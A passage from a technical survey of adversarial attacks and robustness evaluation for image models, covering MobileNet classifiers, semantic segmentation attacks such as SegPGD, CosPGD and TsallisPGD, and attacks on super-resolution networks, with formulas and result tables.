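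On the other common input scales, the same number would mean an even smaller change. The instructions in *REOM*, the tool's public code repository, include a sample attack command with a budget of 0.01, 400 iterations and a step of 0.0001. They specify neither the norm nor the pixel scale, so the size of the perturbations is unknown.

Perhaps the budget limited the change to each pixel value, as an L∞ budget does. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 would then allow a change of 2.55 levels out of 255, and 89% success on ImageNet would be unremarkable. A budget of 1.0 would let the attack replace the whole picture, so near-total success there would be uninformative. But the 0.60% on the sign language model would be surprisingly low under this reading.

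At 0.01 the models fall into two groups, with four below 3% and five above 41%. Differences in input scaling or real differences in robustness could produce this split. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes how easily scaling differences arise. TensorFlow's MobileNet expects inputs from −1 to 1 and leaves the conversion to outside code, while other networks convert pixels internally, so an ε of 1 means one level for some networks and about 128 for MobileNet. Awad's team added a conversion layer to every network that lacked one.

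Because the scale is unknown, REOM's rates shouldn't be compared with results at ε = 8/255, and the nine models shouldn't be ranked against each other. Direct and transfer attacks can still be compared, provided each pair used the same scale.

### MobileNets with standard training

Standard training, which uses only clean images, leaves MobileNets with almost no robustness at the usual budgets. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 fooled 8-bit versions of MobileNet and two larger networks on more than 98% of images. Mukta and colleagues used FGSM, a weaker attack, with budgets of 0.01 to 0.1 and fooled MobileNetV2 on 97.6% to 98.8% of images. ResNet50, which has more than seven times as many parameters, was no more robust, with attack success rates of 97.6% to 99.0%. The doubts about input scaling in that study remain, but its results agree with the PGD experiments. These accuracies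 are already so close to zero that AutoAttack could hardly lower them.

Higher accuracy figures for MobileNets under attack need checking before they are taken as evidence of robustness. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on four small datasets and attacked it with perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. On handwritten digits, accuracy never fell below 69.62% under PGD, but FGSM lowered it to 10.22%. Because PGD takes many steps and FGSM only one, this gap shows that the PGD attack was poorly optimized.

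The results for random noise point to a second problem. The fine-tuned network had a clean accuracy of 86.20% on CIFAR-10, but no more than 43.09% at any noise level. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest noise budget is a quarter of a pixel level, and noise that faint shouldn't halve a network's accuracy. The noise test may have fed images to the network differently from the clean evaluation, in which case much of the accuracy was lost before any attack.

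### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training teaches a network on attacked images. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where E is the average over the training data. The inner part searches for the most damaging change to each image, usually with a few PGD steps. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Both parts repeat throughout training, so the attack keeps adapting to the network.

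This is expensive. With seven PGD steps, every weight update needs eight gradient computations instead of one. Awad and colleagues used a cheaper version called free adversarial training, which obtains the gradients for the pixels and the weights from the same backward pass and uses each batch of images several times in a row. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures this way with ε = 2/255 and four passes over each batch, then tested them with 20 steps of PGD on all 50,000 validation images. These are some of the results, with ε in levels out of 255:

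| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.6M | 56.59% | 41.48% | 27.41% | 9.30% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5M | 58.52% | 43.50% | 29.97% | 11.67% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3M | 64.66% | 49.83% | 34.82% | 13.59% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5M | 58.81% | 43.89% | 29.83% | 11.19% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6M | 60.59% | 45.33% | 31.49% | 13.21% |
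| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7M | 68.60% | 55.18% | 40.84% | 18.54% |
| ViT-Base/32 | 88.2M | 59.25% | 42.55% | 27.51% | 9.16% |

Under attack at the perturbation budget used in its training, MobileNetV2 still labels about 30% of images correctly, roughly half as many as without an attack. The 30% figure is probably too high. According to the paper, testers generally set the PGD step size to ε divided by the number of steps. If Awad's team did the same, 20 steps from the clean image could only just reach the edge of the budget. AutoAttack would be a better test, but Reznik and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for networks more than six times the size of MobileNetV2.

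The adversarially trained models were much less accurate on images that had not been attacked. On a sample of 2,000 such images, the standard version of MobileNetV3-Large was right 73.05% of the time and the adversarially trained version 57.15%, or about 16 more errors per 100 images. Across the eight architectures for which the paper gives both figures, the loss ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points. Adversarial training may not account for all of the loss, because the standard versions used TensorFlow's published weights, while Awad's team trained their own convolutional networks without extra data augmentation (random changes to the training images that usually improve accuracy).

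Adversarial training also gives attackers better substitutes. Awad and colleagues computed adversarial images on one network and tested them on others at ε = 16, using an attack that averages gradients over darkened versions of the picture. The adversarially trained MobileNetV3-Large had 38.85% accuracy on images from a standard EfficientNet-B0, but 5.00% on images from an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0. The standard MobileNetV3-Large fell to between 5% and 6% in both cases. An attacker with a good substitute can therefore greatly reduce accuracy without the target's weights, at least at this large budget, and the low transfer rates in the REOM experiment don't show how well a determined attacker would do.

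### Does small size make a network less robust?

Network size makes little practical difference under standard training, because PGD breaks large and small networks alike. Smaller networks usually do worse than larger ones of the same design after adversarial training, but design and training method can matter more than size.

Awad and colleagues found that accuracy at ε = 2 rises from 34.82% for EfficientNet-B0 to 40.84% for B7, and from 27.41% for the small version of MobileNetV3 to 29.83% for the large one. Across different designs, larger networks are not always more accurate under attack. MobileNetV2 beats ViT-Base/32, which has 25 times as many parameters, and EfficientNet-B0 is 5 percentage points ahead of NASNetMobile, another network for phones with the same 5.3 million parameters. Across all 36 networks, accuracy at ε = 2 has a rank correlation of about 0.49 with parameter count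 and 0.87 with clean accuracy. The correlation with clean accuracy is partly built in, because images a network misclassifies without an attack can't add to its accuracy under attack. Even so, much of the apparent fragility of MobileNets comes from their lower accuracy on ordinary images. At ε = 2, MobileNetV2 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and ResNet50 keeps 52%.

The training method can matter more than model size. Reznik and colleagues tested two versions of Swin-B, a vision transformer with 87.8 million parameters, from different research teams. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, one keeps 38.8% accuracy and the other 53.1%. A ConvNeXt a third of their size keeps 50.1%. A MobileNet trained with the best current methods might therefore do considerably better than the 11% that Awad's team measured at that budget.

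Small networks are harder to make robust because keeping a whole region around each image on the correct side of the boundary requires a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. In earlier research, Mądry and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity lost clean accuracy when they gained any robustness, and that the smallest learned nothing useful when trained against PGD. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied only the number of filters in Inception v3, which isolates the effect of size better than comparing different designs. It measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. This ratio rose with size in adversarially trained networks, with some exceptions under iterative attacks, but was highest at an intermediate size in networks trained without adversarial examples.

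Network size was less closely linked to robustness across architecture families than within them. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that architecture mattered more than size among 18 ImageNet networks, although a MobileNet with 1.5 million parameters was among the more vulnerable. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also found that larger networks tended to be more robust within a family, but that size and robustness had little correlation across families.

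A weak attack can make network size seem to improve robustness more than it does. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compared four CIFAR-10 networks trained with 7-step PGD and attributed the gains over the small ResNet-20 to larger capacity. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, ResNet-20 kept 43.12% accuracy, MobileNetV2 44.42% and the much larger Wide ResNet-34-10 44.45%. In the same table, the order reverses under CW, an attack whose loss compares the correct class's logit with the highest wrong one. ResNet-20 kept 39.78%, MobileNetV2 30.24% and the Wide ResNet 26.58%.

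Developers who need a small network can also train it to imitate a large robust one, a method called robustness distillation. *ProARD* (2025) argues that ordinary adversarial training is less effective in lightweight networks because their capacity is limited, and proposes distillation to produce robust networks in a range of sizes.

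## Semantic segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attack has to cause hundreds of thousands of misclassifications with a single perturbation. Ordinary PGD is inefficient at this because it keeps increasing the loss on pixels that are already misclassified. Relying on it for testing can therefore overestimate a model's robustness.

### Why the average pixel loss misleads PGD

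Applied to segmentation, plain PGD raises the average cross-entropy over all N pixels:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of pixel i. The term −ln pᵢ has no upper limit, so it keeps growing long after the pixel's label has changed.

Suppose a two-class model labels 100 pixels, and p is the probability it assigns to a pixel's correct class. An attack has already fooled the model on 60 pixels, where p = 0.1. The other 40 are still labeled correctly, with p = 0.9. Lowering p to 0.01 on the 60 wrong pixels would add 138 to the summed cross-entropy loss without changing any labels. Lowering p to 0.4 on the 40 correct pixels would change all their labels but add only 32.

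The gradient of the cross-entropy loss gives more weight to pixels the model already misclassifies. With two classes, the derivative of a pixel's loss with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.1 therefore contributes nine times as much to the image gradient as a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9, if both pixels' logits are equally sensitive to the image.

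*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that misclassified pixels accounted for most of the loss throughout an attack on PSPNet, a common segmentation network. A rising loss is therefore a poor sign of the attack's progress, and Gu's team tracked the share of misclassified pixels instead.

*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) shows another way PGD can stall. In one example, the attack made the model label most of the image as a single class, which was the correct class for one region. That region stayed correctly labelled, and further steps did little to change it.

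### Giving the pixels different weights

Newer attacks keep PGD's steps and projection but change how much each pixel counts. SegPGD splits the loss into two sums:

L = (1/N) [(1 − λ) Σ_correct Lᵢ + λ Σ_wrong Lᵢ], with λ = (t − 1)/2T,

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The attack starts with only the correct pixels and ends by treating both groups almost equally. Keeping λ at zero worked less well for Gu's team, because pixels that the attack ignored could return to their correct labels as the perturbation changed.

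CosPGD replaces this two-way split with a continuous weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

w = p / √(Σ pₖ²),

where the sum runs over all classes k. The weight is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. Because it needs no verdict of right or wrong, CosPGD also works on image restoration.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, introduced two further losses. Masked cross-entropy drops every wrong pixel from the sum and takes it back if it becomes correct again. The Jensen-Shannon loss measures how far the predicted probabilities lie from the correct answer, and for a single correct class it simplifies to

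JS = ln 2 + ½ [p ln p − (1 + p) ln(1 + p)].

It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so a hopelessly wrong pixel has little more to add.

The most recent of these attacks comes from Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*. Its loss has an adjustable parameter q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

The derivative of the Tsallis cross-entropy with respect to p, the probability assigned to a pixel's correct class, equals that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by p^(1−q). When q is below 1, this factor gives more weight to pixels that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the logit is largest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and approaches 0 as q approaches 1. TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it concentrates on confident pixels at first and ends with ordinary cross-entropy.

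The table gives the weights for the two example pixels in a run of 300 steps, with their probabilities held fixed to show the effect of the schedule alone. For the Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis losses, the weight is the slope relative to cross-entropy. The last two columns multiply each weight by 1 − p and compare the resulting pulls.

| Attack | Weights at first step (correct, wrong) | Weights at last step (correct, wrong) | Pull at first step (correct : wrong) | Pull at last step (correct : wrong) |
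|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 : 9 | 1 : 9 |
| SegPGD | 1, 0 | 0.502, 0.498 | correct only | 1 : 8.9 |
| CosPGD | 0.994, 0.110 | 0.994, 0.110 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Masked | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | correct only | correct only |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.336, 0.120 | 0.336, 0.120 | 1 : 3.2 | 1 : 3.2 |
| TsallisPGD | 0.729, 0.001 | 1, 1 | 81 : 1 | 1 : 9 |

The probabilities also change during an actual attack. If the misclassified pixel's true-class probability falls to p = 0.01, the correctly classified pixel contributes about ten times as much to the gradient as the misclassified one under CosPGD, and about one and a half times as much under the Jensen-Shannon loss. Under plain PGD, the misclassified pixel already contributes more, and its advantage grows slightly.

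*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works in the opposite order to TsallisPGD. It starts with sensitive pixels, selected by the model's confidence, and then spreads to pixels on which the model is more confident. The paper also reports better results than earlier attacks, but Matyasko's comparison doesn't include this attack, so it is unclear which order works better.

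### Six attacks in 21 settings

Agnihotri et al. attacked a DeepLabV3 network on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. After 100 steps at ε = 8/255, PGD reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero.

Matyasko and colleagues ran a broader comparison, which also used Cityscapes street scenes and the varied scenes of ADE20K. They attacked seven models at three L∞ budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. Four of the models were PSPNets, two with standard training and two with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training. These were attacked at 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The other three, two UPerNets and a Segmenter, had stronger adversarial training and were attacked at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255.

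Every attack had 300 iterations, one random start and Auto-PGD's adaptive steps, so only the loss differed. These are some of the remaining pixel accuracies in percent, with ε in levels out of 255, followed by the average ranks over all settings (1 is the strongest attack):

| Model and dataset | Clean | ε | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
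| PSPNet, standard, Cityscapes | 95.3 | 0.25 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT, VOC | 94.1 | 0.5 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| UPerNet, robust, VOC | 92.7 | 4 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| UPerNet, robust, VOC | 92.7 | 12 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Segmenter, robust, ADE20K | 69.1 | 8 | 39.8 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
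| Average rank, pixel accuracy | | | 5.95 | 4.05 | 2.81 | 3.71 | 2.43 | 1.38 |
| Average rank, mIoU | | | 5.86 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 3.86 | 2.76 | 1.57 |

TsallisPGD was best or tied for best in 16 of the 21 settings on pixel accuracy and in 13 on mIoU. In the other five settings on accuracy, all with PSPNets, the masked loss did better. The ranks exaggerate the gap between these two newer attacks, which never differed by more than 2 points of accuracy. Plain PGD trailed TsallisPGD by up to 22 points, so a tester gains far more by switching from plain PGD to either newer attack than by choosing the better of the two.

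The masked loss did better than SegPGD here, although it is close to the λ = 0 setting that Gu's team rejected. Gu's runs used a fixed step size, whereas Auto-PGD shrinks its steps and returns to the best image found, which probably makes it harder for misclassified pixels to return to the correct class.

No attack is strongest in every setting because the pixels worth attacking depend on the model and the budget. Matyasko's team tested this by holding q fixed. On the robust UPerNet, the q that reduced pixel accuracy most was 0.5 at ε = 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255, and the Segmenter showed the same pattern. This is probably because a small budget can flip only pixels the model is already unsure about, so attacking pixels it classifies confidently achieves little. The masked loss, which targets only correctly classified pixels, was the weakest attack on the UPerNet at 4/255. On Cityscapes,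 the best q rose slightly with the budget, from −2 to −1, though these two values were almost tied at the smallest budget.

Combining several runs helps for the same reason. On the UPerNet at 12/255, accuracy on the validation images was 31.5% with the best fixed q and 27.2% when the most damaging result among several values of q was taken for each image.

The standard PSPNet collapses under a perturbation of a quarter of a pixel level, but saving the image as an 8-bit file would round that perturbation away. Budgets that small are still useful for comparing attacks and models, which would be impossible if every score were zero.

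### Most standard models fail at 8/255

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) benchmarks segmentation models and object detectors. Its segmentation half, SemSegBench, covers 76 trained models on four datasets. It tests them against three attacks (PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, each at 20 iterations) and 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption, for a total of 2,052 evaluations. Each model's reliability score is its lowest mIoU under any of the three attacks.

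At an L∞ budget of 8/255, almost all the models failed completely. According to the benchmark paper, this budget was too strong to show any relationship between robustness and clean accuracy. Models did somewhat better under L2 attacks, where those with higher clean mIoU also had higher mIoU under attack. The L∞ and L2 budgets permit different amounts of change, so these results don't show that the models resist L2 attacks better in general.

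The attacks ran for at most 20 iterations, on the grounds that this is enough to compare models. This is reasonable for scores already near zero, which a longer run could hardly lower. Where models keep some accuracy, however, a short run can rank them in the wrong order. In experiments by Agnihotri and colleagues, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations of SegPGD but less robust after five or more.

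### Compact networks

Small segmentation networks also fail under white-box gradient attacks. In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a 2.2-million-parameter DeepLab model with a MobileNetV2 backbone (the part that extracts features from the image). Its mIoU on clean Cityscapes images was about 73%. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, ten steps of PGD computed on the model itself lowered this to 1.1%, while a single FGSM step lowered it to 20.7%. SegPGD lowered it to 2.2%, but the difference from PGD has little practical meaning so close to zero.

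PGD did not need the whole budget. The attacked images had a PSNR of about 40 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 2.6 levels, compared with the 8 allowed.

The same model resisted transferred images much better. PGD computed on two DeepLab models with larger ResNet backbones left its mIoU at 39.9% and 38.8%. He's team then tried methods designed for transfer:

| Attack computed on the ResNet50 model | mIoU of the MobileNetV2 model | Typical pixel change, in levels |
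|---|---|---|
| PGD | 39.9% | 2.6 |
| PGD with random resizing at each step | 25.8% | 2.6 |
| PGD with momentum | 17.5% | 5.8 |
| Momentum, resizing and smoothed gradients | 7.9% | 5.7 |

The pixel changes in the table are derived from the reported PSNR values. Momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, also used more of the budget, so some of its advantage may come from larger changes. Random resizing helped without making the changes larger. The 39.9% result was therefore mostly due to the attack's limits, and with a better method, an attacker without the phone model's weights could still have ruined most of its output.

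A newer compact design gives almost the same result. In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and Shin (2025) attacked SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation model, with its smallest backbone, MiT-B0. At 8/255 and 20 steps, its Cityscapes mIoU fell from 60.58% to 1.06% under PGD, 0.38% under SegPGD and 0.00% under CosPGD. PGD images generated on four convolutional models left its mIoU between 48.8% and 50.3%. The paper's own attack, which disturbs the network's internal features instead of its final scores, lowered this to between 36.6% and 41.3%.

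These experiments, which used research models, show that compact designs are no safer than large ones under direct attack. A converted 8-bit version would still need its own test, especially because segmentation networks often contain resizing operators that are hard to reproduce exactly.

### Robust models under stronger attacks

Several teams had published segmentation models that seemed to withstand perturbations of 8/255 while keeping nearly all their clean accuracy. This was surprising because adversarial training usually makes image classifiers noticeably less accurate on clean images. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (ECCV 2024), Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity suspected that the tests had been too weak.

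Halmosi and colleagues collected 22 adversarially trained models, some already published and others they trained with the published methods. They attacked every validation image in ten ways at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. Four of the attacks came from the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) by Croce, Singh and Hein, including those using the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses. Two searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the model misclassify all or nearly all the pixels. Another two used different step sizes for an older method that ignores pixels once they are misclassified. The last two, which Halmosi and colleagues developed, replaced PGD's sign steps with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent history of the gradient.

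The table shows how the mIoU of PSPNets fell as the tests became stronger. The PGD figures come from Gu and colleagues, and the last column from Halmosi and colleagues:

| Dataset and training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Worst of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DDC-AT | 28.46% | 10.51% | 0.00% |
| VOC, PGD training | 20.04% | 13.89% | 0.06% |
| VOC, SegPGD training | 26.60% | 14.49% | 0.02% |
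| Cityscapes, DDC-AT | 24.40% | 12.97% | 0.01% |
| Cityscapes, PGD training | 28.79% | 3.95% | 0.04% |
| Cityscapes, SegPGD training | 33.52% | 13.04% | 0.01% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. The SegPGD models in the last column are Halmosi's retrained versions, because Gu's were not public, and the two teams prepared the test images differently. These differences are unlikely to explain why every model ended within a tenth of a point of zero.

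All these models were trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked images. When Halmosi's team trained PSPNet only on images attacked with SegPGD, it kept a Cityscapes mIoU of 20.29% under the ten attacks, but its clean mIoU was 31.19%, less than half the 66.28% of a normally trained network. The models trained on mixed batches had seemed to avoid the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness because the tests were weak.

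Croce's team had already reported that existing attacks severely overestimated robustness. They started their own models from backbones adversarially trained on ImageNet, which cut training time by up to a factor of six, and these models did best in the re-evaluation. The smaller of the two, a UPerNet, had a pixel accuracy on VOC of 92.75% on clean images and 71.84% under the ten attacks, while its mIoU fell from 72.09% to 32.79%. TsallisPGD alone left 72.8% accuracy on a UPerNet of the same design at the same budget, so one good modern attack can come close to the combination of ten. The mIoU under TsallisPGD, 39.0%, was further from the combined result, perhaps partly because Matyasko's team cropped the images.

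Halmosi's results also complicate the case against plain cross-entropy. The strongest single attack on a DeepLabv3 trained only on SegPGD images combined cross-entropy with Adam. It reduced mIoU, averaged per image, to 23.11%, compared with 25.14% for the Jensen-Shannon attack and 21.82% for all ten attacks combined. On the corresponding PSPNet, this attack was the most damaging on two thirds of the Cityscapes images. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter as much as the loss, and a different optimiser might change Matyasko's ranking.

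### What pixel accuracy and mIoU hide

If an attack erases a person who fills 10% of a perfectly segmented photograph, pixel accuracy falls only to 90%, but mIoU drops from 1 to 0.45, as in the all-background example in the first section. If the attack instead labels another 10% of the frame as a person, pixel accuracy is again 90%, but IoU is 0.89 for the background and 0.50 for the person, so mIoU is 0.69. In a portrait app, the first attack leaves nothing to cut out, while the second adds some stray background to the cutout. Pixel accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, and a test that requires 60% of pixels to change would count neither as a failure.

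On a dataset with many classes, misclassifying very few pixels can change mIoU substantially. Suppose one of 21 classes makes up 0.1% of all pixels. An attack that makes the model miss every pixel of that class lowers pixel accuracy by at most 0.1 points but can lower mIoU by almost 5 points. An attack that raises the average pixel loss does not specifically target such a class. This is one reason the attack that produces the lowest pixel accuracy often does not produce the lowest mIoU. At 0.25/255 on the Cityscapes PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, TsallisPGD produced the lowest accuracy (62.9%), while CosPGD produced the lowest mIoU (32.1%).

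The result also depends on when the tester takes the average. Most studies add up the pixels of each class over the whole dataset and then compute one IoU per class. Halmosi's team calls this CmIoU and compares it with NmIoU, which computes the mIoU of each image and averages those. Consider two pictures of 100 pixels each, one with a bird of 50 pixels and the other with a bird of 2. An attack leaves the first picture alone and erases the small bird:

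| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 198/200 | 0.99 |
| mIoU over the dataset | (50/52 + 148/150)/2 | 0.97 |
| mIoU per image | (1 + (0/2 + 98/100)/2)/2 | 0.75 |

The attack has destroyed one of two results, but only the per-image average falls sharply.

Halmosi's team concludes that the robust UPerNet from Croce's team has learned to segment large objects robustly at the expense of small ones. Under the ten attacks, its mIoU on VOC was 32.79% when calculated over the whole dataset but 13.20% when averaged over individual images. In the team's examples, the attacks completely remove small birds from the predicted segmentation but leave much of a large one.

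Background pixels inflate the scores further, because they make up 74% of the VOC validation set. Without them, the UPerNet's accuracy under attack was 52.99% instead of 71.84%. The effect is stronger for the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images. Its clean accuracy was 79.12%, but a model that labelled every pixel as background would score 74%. The PSPNet labelled only 38.46% of object pixels correctly before any attack, and 9.06% under attack.

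## Super-resolution

An attack on a super-resolution model tries to make the enlarged picture differ as much as possible from a reference picture, because the model outputs a picture rather than a label. The tester has to choose the reference and decide how much damage counts as a failure, since any change to an upscaler's input will partly carry through to its output.

### Two references

Let x be the small input, f(x) the model's enlarged output and h the true high-resolution image. An attack that uses the clean output as its reference solves

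max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²,

while one that uses the true image solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − h‖².

Comparing the attacked output with the model's output on the clean input measures how stable the model is, while comparing it with the true image measures how poor the output can become. A true image exists only when the tester made the small picture by shrinking a larger one. *RefSR-Adv* (Dai and Jiang, 2026) states its objective with the true image but computes the attack against the clean output, because an attacker would not have the original. It then scores the damage against the true image.

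PSNR against the clean output and PSNR against the true image are similar when the damage is large. Suppose the clean output has a PSNR of 33 dB against the true image, which is a typical error of 5.7 levels, and the attack moves the output by 36 levels. The attacked output then has a PSNR of 17.0 dB against the clean output and between 15.7 and 18.5 dB against the true image, depending on whether the two errors add up or cancel. At very small attack budgets, the model's ordinary error can account for most of the difference from the true image.

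Like a classifier's change rate, a stability score needs to be reported with the model's score on clean images, because a model that returns the same grey image for every input is perfectly stable even though its output is useless.

### Why PGD needs a random start

With the clean output as reference, the gradient of the squared error is

2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)),

where J holds the derivatives of the output values with respect to the input values. At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves the original image. With the true image as reference this happens only if the clean output is already perfect or its error happens to give a zero gradient.

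A toy model that sharpens two neighbouring pixels shows how a random start helps:

y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, y₂ = 2x₂ − x₁.

Both pixels begin at 100, and ε is 8. From a random start of (+1, +0.5), the gradient is (6, −3), so PGD raises the first pixel and lowers the second until they reach +8 and −8. The outputs then move by +24 and −24. From a start of (+1, +0.9), the gradient is (2.8, 1.0), so PGD raises both pixels to +8 and stops there, and the outputs also rise by only 8. One random start is therefore enough for PGD to make progress but may lead to a much weaker attack.

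Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, used the unsquared distance to the clean output and started from the original image. The gradient is undefined at that starting point because it involves dividing zero by zero. Their attack clearly did move away from that point, so their code must have handled the first step differently. A reimplementation of the published formula should add a random start, as Dai and Jiang did.

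### Measuring amplification

Changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, and changing every value by 16 levels gives 24.0 dB. These are the lowest input PSNRs possible within those perturbation budgets. An output PSNR of 30 dB at ε = 8/255 could therefore mean that the model passed the change through without amplifying it.

Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, define a model's gain as the L2 length of the output change divided by that of the input change. This works for their face-restoration models, whose inputs and outputs are the same size. In fourfold super-resolution, the output has 16 times as many pixels, so simply copying each pixel into a 4×4 block would give a gain of 4. Using the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value removes this effect:

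amplification ratio = RMS output change / RMS input change = 10^((PSNR_in − PSNR_out)/20),

where both PSNRs compare attacked with clean images. Copying pixels now gives a ratio of 1.

Choi and colleagues attacked EDSR, a convolutional super-resolution network, on five standard test images at ε = 8/255. The input PSNR was 41.37 dB and the output PSNR 17.05 dB. The difference of 24.32 dB corresponds to a ratio of 16.4. Bicubic upscaling, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of 16 old ones, provides a baseline. For independent random noise, the common version of its weights gives a ratio of 0.81, because averaging cancels part of the noise:

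| Input change of 2.2 levels | Upscaler | Output change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Bicubic | 1.8 levels | 0.81 |
| Uniform brightening | Bicubic | 2.2 levels | 1 |
| Attack | EDSR | 35.8 levels | 16.4 |

The bicubic rows are calculated, and the EDSR row comes from the reported PSNRs. A full test would also run the attack through bicubic upscaling and equally strong noise through EDSR. If noise had a ratio of 2 in EDSR, for example, the attack's direction would account for roughly another factor of 8.

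The tester should measure how much an attack changes the picture the user sees. In one super-resolution app that Wu and colleagues examined, the code multiplies the network's output by 255 and clips it to the range from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a raw output from 0.8 to 1.6, the change before clipping is 204 levels, but the displayed pixel rises by only 51, from 204 to 255.

### Eight networks from 2019

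Choi and colleagues tested eight pretrained networks and bicubic interpolation, all at fourfold enlargement. They used budgets from 1/255 to 32/255 and 50 iterations of the basic iterative method. These are the results at 8/255 on 100 photographs, measured against each network's clean output:

| Network | Parameters | Output PSNR | Typical output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARN-M | 0.3M | 26.66 dB | 12 levels |
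| CARN | 1.1M | 19.40 dB | 27 levels |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5M | 19.19 dB | 28 levels |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3M | 15.02 dB | 45 levels |
| RCAN | 15.6M | 15.89 dB | 41 levels |
| RRDB | 16.7M | 14.59 dB | 48 levels |
| ESRGAN | 16.7M | 9.57 dB | 85 levels |
| EDSR | 43.1M | 16.14 dB | 40 levels |

Most attacked outputs had patterns like fingerprints across them. Bicubic interpolation was much more stable than any of the networks, although its outputs were less detailed when the images were not attacked.

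Smaller networks were more robust, the reverse of the usual pattern in adversarially trained classifiers. CARN-M, a lightweight version of CARN for mobile use, was the most stable network. EDSR and its smaller baseline version give a cleaner comparison because they share a design, and the baseline had a 3 dB advantage. The researchers also link vulnerability to the number of layers, since each convolution spreads a perturbation to neighbouring pixels. When they changed only the centre of the input, damage appeared outside that area. Depth can't explain CARN-M's result, though, because it has 43 layers and CARN has 34.

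Gradient masking does not seem to explain CARN-M's relative robustness either, because the direct attack was stronger than attacks computed on the other seven networks, which left CARN-M's output at 33.5 dB or higher. Even so, CARN-M's output changed at least 1.5 times as much as its input, which could change by no more than 8 levels.

The small networks are more relevant to phones. The eight super-resolution models that Wu and colleagues took from apps had a median size of about 2 MB, enough for half a million 32-bit weights or two million 8-bit weights.

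Training for realistic detail made networks less stable. ESRGAN has the same structure as RRDB, but its training also used a second network to assess whether its images looked real, which encourages sharp texture. ESRGAN's output changed by 85 levels, compared with 48 for RRDB. Dai and Jiang found a similar pattern on one dataset, where all four of their designs lost more SSIM when trained with a second network of this kind and a perceptual loss than when trained to minimise pixel error alone.

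Choi's team also found perturbations that each worked on many images, though less well than perturbations made for a single image. Two simple defences helped. Shrinking the attacked input by one pixel and resizing it back raised EDSR's output from 16.14 to 25.01 dB, and averaging the outputs for flipped and rotated copies raised it to 23.47 dB. Both figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

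### Small steps may have hidden some of the damage

The 2019 attack moved each pixel by ε/50 per iteration, so a pixel could reach the limit of ε only if all 50 steps moved it in the same direction. At ε = 8/255, EDSR's inputs changed by only 2.2 levels on average. A later experiment suggests that the small steps made the attack much weaker.

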